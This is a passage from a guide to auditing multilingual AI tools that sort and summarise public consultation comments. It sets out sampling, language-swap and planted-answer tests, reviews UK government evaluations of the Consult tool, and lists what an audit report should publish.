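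Auditors have to stratify the sample by language, drawing a set number of comments from each one. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a calculator that estimates how many responses officials should read to avoid missing a main theme. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of responses, the recommended random sample is 120. In the city with 9,000 English, 700 French and 300 Portuguese comments, a random sample of 120 would have a 75% chance of missing all 24 requests for ticket machines with a Portuguese menu. A sample of 120 Portuguese comments would include about ten of them. Each sample should also include comments that the clustering algorithm left out as noise. As in the earlier tests, auditors have to report accuracy separately for each language.

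The readers can follow a procedure the Department for Transport used for one question. Its researchers listed themes from 50 responses, labelled the next 50 separately, and discussed any new themes before continuing. The city's readers should work on a mixture of languages, because they also have to decide which French and Portuguese comments belong together.

### The language-swap test

Suppose the team takes 200 French and 200 Portuguese comments. A translator puts each comment into English, and a native speaker rewords it in its original language without changing its meaning. The analyst keeps the clusters fixed and checks which cluster each new version would join.

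| | Changes group when paraphrased | Stays when paraphrased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes group when translated | 18 | 70 | 88 |
| Stays when translated | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Total | 36 | 364 | 400 |

Translating the comments moves 22% of them to a different cluster, but rewording them in the same language moves 9%, probably because those comments lie near the border between two clusters. The team can therefore attribute 22 − 9 = 13 percentage points to translation. Without the paraphrases, it would attribute all 22 to the change of language.

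Comments that move in both tests, or in neither, cancel out of this difference. The calculation therefore needs only the 70 that move under translation alone and the 18 that move under paraphrase alone:

excess = (70 − 18) / 400 = 0.13

standard error = √(70 + 18 − (70 − 18)² / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.0225

The 95% interval is 0.13 ± 1.96 × 0.0225, or about 8.6 to 17.4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole excess. But, as in the minimal-pair test, the paraphrases have to change the wording substantially. Otherwise, some of the 13 points may come from the amount of rewording.

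The team should also calculate the excess for each language, because the same totals could come from different results in French and Portuguese. For example, the totals would be the same if translation moved 26 French comments and 62 Portuguese comments, while paraphrase moved 16 French and 20 Portuguese. The excess would be 5 points for French and 21 for Portuguese.

A comment that changes group may have moved to a better one. The team can check by comparing the 70 comments with the readers' groups. If 50 of them moved into the group the readers had chosen, the software had misplaced the originals, and language splitting is the likely cause. That is a reason to change the encoder or translate everything. If 50 moved out of the right group, the translation probably lost something, which is a reason to improve the translation or embed the originals.

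Translating the comments into English and back can also help explain why they change groups. The round trip includes two translations but ends in the original language. If a Portuguese comment changes group in English and returns to its first group after the round trip, the language of the text is a more likely cause than a loss of meaning.

### Which findings change

A comment can change group without affecting anything the council will read. The team should therefore repeat the whole run, changing one thing at a time, and compare the findings. These results are invented:

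| Finding in the draft report | Another encoder | Another seed | Everything in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most residents support free buses | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Speakers of all three languages feel unsafe on night buses | No Portuguese speakers | Holds | Holds |
| Cost is the main concern of French speakers | Holds | Safety comes first | Safety comes first |

The city can publish the first finding with some confidence. Bilingual readers can settle the second by reading the Portuguese comments on night buses. The third finding depends on a random number, so the city should report that cost and safety are about equally common among French speakers.

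Official evaluations use a similar check, but their version would miss small languages. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the government team that built Consult, examined a consultation on health and disability benefits. Reviewers' corrections moved themes by an average of half a place in the ranking. The team left out themes found in fewer than 5% of responses, since small changes in their counts can cause large changes in rank. In the city's consultation, that rule would exclude both night buses (400 comments, or 4%) and ticket machines (24 comments, or 0.24%). Ranking themes within each language would keep ticket machines, which appear in 8% of the Portuguese comments.

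Language models need more reruns than encoders do, because their output can vary even when nothing has changed. The Department for Transport averaged the results of its theme generation tests over five runs. An audit also applies only to the prompt and model versions it tested. The department found that small changes to a prompt affected the results, and it had to revise and retest its prompts whenever it upgraded the model.

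The probability a model assigns to a label is a poor substitute for these checks. The department had hoped to use its models' probabilities to measure uncertainty, but they were close to 1 for every label the team tested, including those that human reviewers considered wrong.

### Why test comments need native writers

Translating a set of English test comments is the quickest way to test other languages. The language-swap test needs translations because it compares versions of the same comment. But translations are weaker evidence of how the pipeline handles comments residents write in those languages.

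A September 2026 study, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, compared text written by native speakers with translated text in Hausa and Yoruba, two West African languages. Native speakers wrote 100 pairs of messages in each language, with one message expressing pleasure and the other annoyance about the same topic. The researchers fed the messages to four language models. In each model, they subtracted the internal state for the annoyed message from the state for the pleased one and averaged the differences to get a direction that represents sentiment. They then repeated this with translated messages and measured the cosine similarity between the directions.

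| Compared with native writing | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| English messages translated by people | 0.338 |
| English messages translated by machine | 0.398 |
| Native messages translated into English and back | 0.756 |

The translated messages gave directions quite different from those of native writing. Some of the gap is noise, since even two halves of the native Yoruba messages often gave very different directions. The researchers therefore estimated how similar the directions would be if noise were the only cause. The similarity fell short of this estimate by a statistically clear margin in seven of 15 comparisons for machine translation, but in none for human translation. The study therefore doesn't show that people translate worse than machines, even though the medians rank human translation lower.

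The native writers also never saw the English messages, so their texts differ in content as well as language. This makes it harder to isolate the effect of translation, but the difference matters to an auditor because residents don't write translations of English comments either. The experiment is a good reason to include native writing in a test, but it studied directions inside language models rather than sentence embeddings or clusters, so it doesn't predict how many comments a pipeline would misplace.

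The high round-trip score could mislead a team that checks its test comments by translating them back. The round-trip texts began as native messages, so they kept much of the native content. A good round trip is therefore little evidence that comments first written in English resemble native ones.

The study also shows that a result can be consistent and wrong. With one model and method, different samples of Yoruba messages gave almost the same direction, with a similarity of 0.943. But this direction was nearly identical (0.997) to one that separated long messages from short ones. A pipeline that sorts comments by length or language could also produce the same clusters in every rerun, so the audit needs people to read the comments in addition to rerunning the pipeline.

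### Planting known answers

Nobody knows the true distribution of opinion in a real set of comments. A team can get around this by adding comments whose opinions it does know to a copy of the data, and then checking whether the summary reports them correctly. Each of the three faults needs a different kind of planted comment:

| Planted comments | Correct result | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A request for better lighting at bus stops, 20 times in each language | One theme containing all 60 | A separate theme for each language (language splitting) |
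| Requests for brighter lights and for dimmer lights, in similar words | Two opposing views | One view called "lighting" (false merging) |
| Support for Sunday buses, to reach work in English and to reach church in Portuguese | Both reasons in the summary | Only the journey to work (framing dominance) |

The team should run one of these tests at a time. Twenty extra comments would hardly affect the 9,000 in English, but they would add 7% to the 300 in Portuguese, which could change the clusters being tested.

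DSIT describes a test of this kind for Consult. The developers generated imaginary people and responses from them that contained known themes. They concluded that Consult's themes represented the data well and that spelling and grammar mistakes did little harm. But such tests are probably too easy. The Department for Transport cites work by Francis and colleagues in which 20 language models found 46% to 80% of the themes that people had identified, but did much better on responses that a language model had written. Native speakers should therefore write the planted comments, with the slang, digressions and half-finished arguments of real ones.

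### How the British government tested Consult

Consult has some of the most detailed published evaluations of any consultation tool. According to the DSIT record, which dates from May 2025, a language model carries out these steps:

1. Add background information to the consultation question.
2. Label each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal.
3. Extract topics from batches of responses.
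4. Merge similar topics and rewrite them in neutral language.
5. Assign each response to any topics it mentions, with a reason.

Officials review and edit the list of themes before the last step. The developers had tried BERTopic, which clusters embeddings, but rejected it partly because users often found its topics hard to understand and assigning several topics to one response was difficult. The results below therefore provide evidence about labelling by a language model, but little about embeddings.

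The evaluations measure agreement with F1. Suppose a reviewer gives a response the themes "cost" and "safety", and Consult gives it only "cost". All of Consult's labels are correct, but it finds only half of the reviewer's, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The evaluators average this score over all responses.

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports the scores for a consultation on water regulation, with two figures because two groups of reviewers took part.

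| Consultation | Consult and reviewers | Reviewers with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water regulation | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Health and disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Agreement between Consult and reviewers appears to be higher than agreement among reviewers. However, reviewers in the Scottish and benefits evaluations saw Consult's labels first and corrected them, so unsure reviewers could leave them unchanged. The Department for Transport's separate tool scored 0.75 against people who had labelled responses without seeing its output, and 0.93 when people corrected its output. The questions differed between the two comparisons, so seeing the output may explain only part of the gap.

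The benefits evaluation also compared scores from different phases. The 0.710 comes from a first phase in which two people reviewed each response, and the 0.816 from a second phase with one reviewer, after officials had given more feedback on the themes. For responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored only 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other, but about 0.86 in the second. Because scores can shift this much between phases, a fair comparison has to use scores from the same phase.

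Another figure in the government's announcement favours Consult because it gave Consult two groups of water reviewers to match, while each group could match only the other. Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, and the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

Earlier tests were less favourable. DSIT reports that Consult matched a senior adviser's themes for 62% of responses, while two other advisers matched them for 70% and 73%. Makinson and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation in which two reviewers reached an F1 of 0.81 with each other, above Consult's 0.76 in Scotland. The evaluations are evidence that Consult labelled English responses about as consistently as a human reviewer, but weaker evidence that it did better. Newer models may well improve on GPT-4o, but the same problems of comparison would remain.

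None of these evaluations includes a score for Welsh or any language other than English. The water consultation covered England and Wales, and about 4% of the 1,648 people who gave their location on the main questionnaire lived in Wales. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran it, doesn't mention responses in Welsh when it describes its methods. Even if 20 of 1,600 responses were in Welsh and Consult got every one wrong, an average score of 0.80 would fall by only 0.01. The Welsh Government's *Welsh technology and artificial intelligence AI summary 2024 2025* describes a Cardiff University pilot that created resources for testing sentiment analysis in Welsh, which a Welsh test of Consult could build on.

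The Department for Transport came closer to testing language. In a survey of about 1,200 people, its tool's F1 was only 0.01 lower for those whose main language wasn't English, well within the margin of error. But these people all wrote in English, and the website that recruited them probably attracts people who write it fairly well. The department also analysed 377 responses from residents of Kharkiv, after government translators had put them into English. The tool scored 0.94 on a sample of 120, but this measures only how well it labelled the translations. If a translator had dropped a "not", the tool and a reviewer reading the English would have agreed on the wrong answer.

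Consult's equality check would be easy to adapt for comparing languages. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers marked a response "none of the above" when it made a relevant point that no theme covered. They did so for 4.41% of responses from people with a disability and 4.39% from people without one. If a city found a rate of 4% for responses in English and 15% for those in Portuguese, it would know that the themes omitted something Portuguese speakers wanted to say. Human reviewers have to apply this label, because in the Scottish evaluation they marked 793 responses "other" and Consult marked only 47.

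There is still time to add such tests before Consult becomes widely available. In a version archived in September 2026, the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says the team is testing Consult on a few live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027.

### What to compare the pipeline with

The city has to weigh a 20% error rate in Portuguese against the faults of its alternatives, which are to pay people to read everything, analyse each language separately, or consult only in English.

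Human coders disagree and make mistakes. In the benefits evaluation, two reviewers chose exactly the same themes for only 65% of responses, even though both had started from Consult's labels. In DSIT's earlier test, people skipped responses, put labels in the wrong place or otherwise broke the procedure in 29 of 1,200 cases. Human coders are also much slower. Consult sorted the water responses in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. A fair test gives the software and a second human coder the same comments and themes, then compares their labels with those of a first coder who has seen neither set. It also includes the translations that human coders would use, because a team that reads Portuguese comments only in English can make the same mistakes as software that does so.

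**Separate analyses for each language** avoid language splitting within each group and let native readers recognise local concepts, but the results are hard to combine. If the French team gives each comment one theme and the Portuguese team gives each comment two, safety could appear twice as often in the Portuguese results even if both groups worry about it equally. Having bilingual readers from both teams label the same 50 comments would expose this difference. Someone still has to match the French themes to the Portuguese ones, which carries the same risk of false merging as matching clusters.

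An English-only consultation may get the highest accuracy score because it excludes the difficult cases. Suppose 300 Portuguese speakers would take part in their own language, but only 100 would do so in English. If the multilingual pipeline represents 80% of the 300 correctly and the English-only one represents 95% of the 100, the multilingual pipeline correctly represents 240 people and the English-only one 95.

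| | Multilingual | English only |
|---|---|---|
| Views represented correctly | 240 | 95 |
| Views misrepresented | 60 | 5 |
| People who don't take part | 0 | 200 |

The multilingual consultation reports far more people's views correctly, but it also misrepresents 55 more people. Misrepresenting them may be worse than leaving them out if the software counts them as supporters of something they oppose. The city can reduce this harm by having bilingual readers check the Portuguese comments, but no later analysis can recover the 200 missing views. A multilingual consultation with this check is therefore the better choice for most cities.

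### What an audit report should publish

Readers need enough detail to judge the results for their own language and to repeat the tests. The report should include:

- the number of comments received, analysed and left out in each language
- the exact models, prompts, settings and dates
- how the team chose the readers, whether they saw the software's output, and how often they agreed with one another
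- the pipeline's accuracy in each language, with the sample size and an interval
- all four counts from the language-swap test for each language
- the results of the planted-answer and minimal-pair tests, including failures
- the non-inferiority test if the team translated comments, and the collective metrics if it predicted votes
- each main finding, with the runs in which it changed
- any repairs made after the audit, and the results of testing again

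Raw agreement can make weak labelling look good. The Department for Transport reports that its tool and human coders agreed on more than 92% of labels, but most of those labels record that a theme is absent. If two people each picked two of 20 themes at random, they would still agree on about 82% of the labels. The report should give F1 or another measure that isn't dominated by absent themes.

The report should explain what the intervals around its percentages cover. The department calculates them by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses, which measures how much a result would vary with a different set of respondents but doesn't measure labelling errors. If 12% of 10,000 comments mention safety, the interval runs from about 11.4% to 12.6%. If reruns with other encoders give results from 8% to 17%, the report should print that range as well.

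The team should publish the audit summary in every language of the consultation and give residents a way to report a comment that the software has misplaced. If the team had too few comments or no suitable reader to test a language, the report should list that language's results as unaudited.
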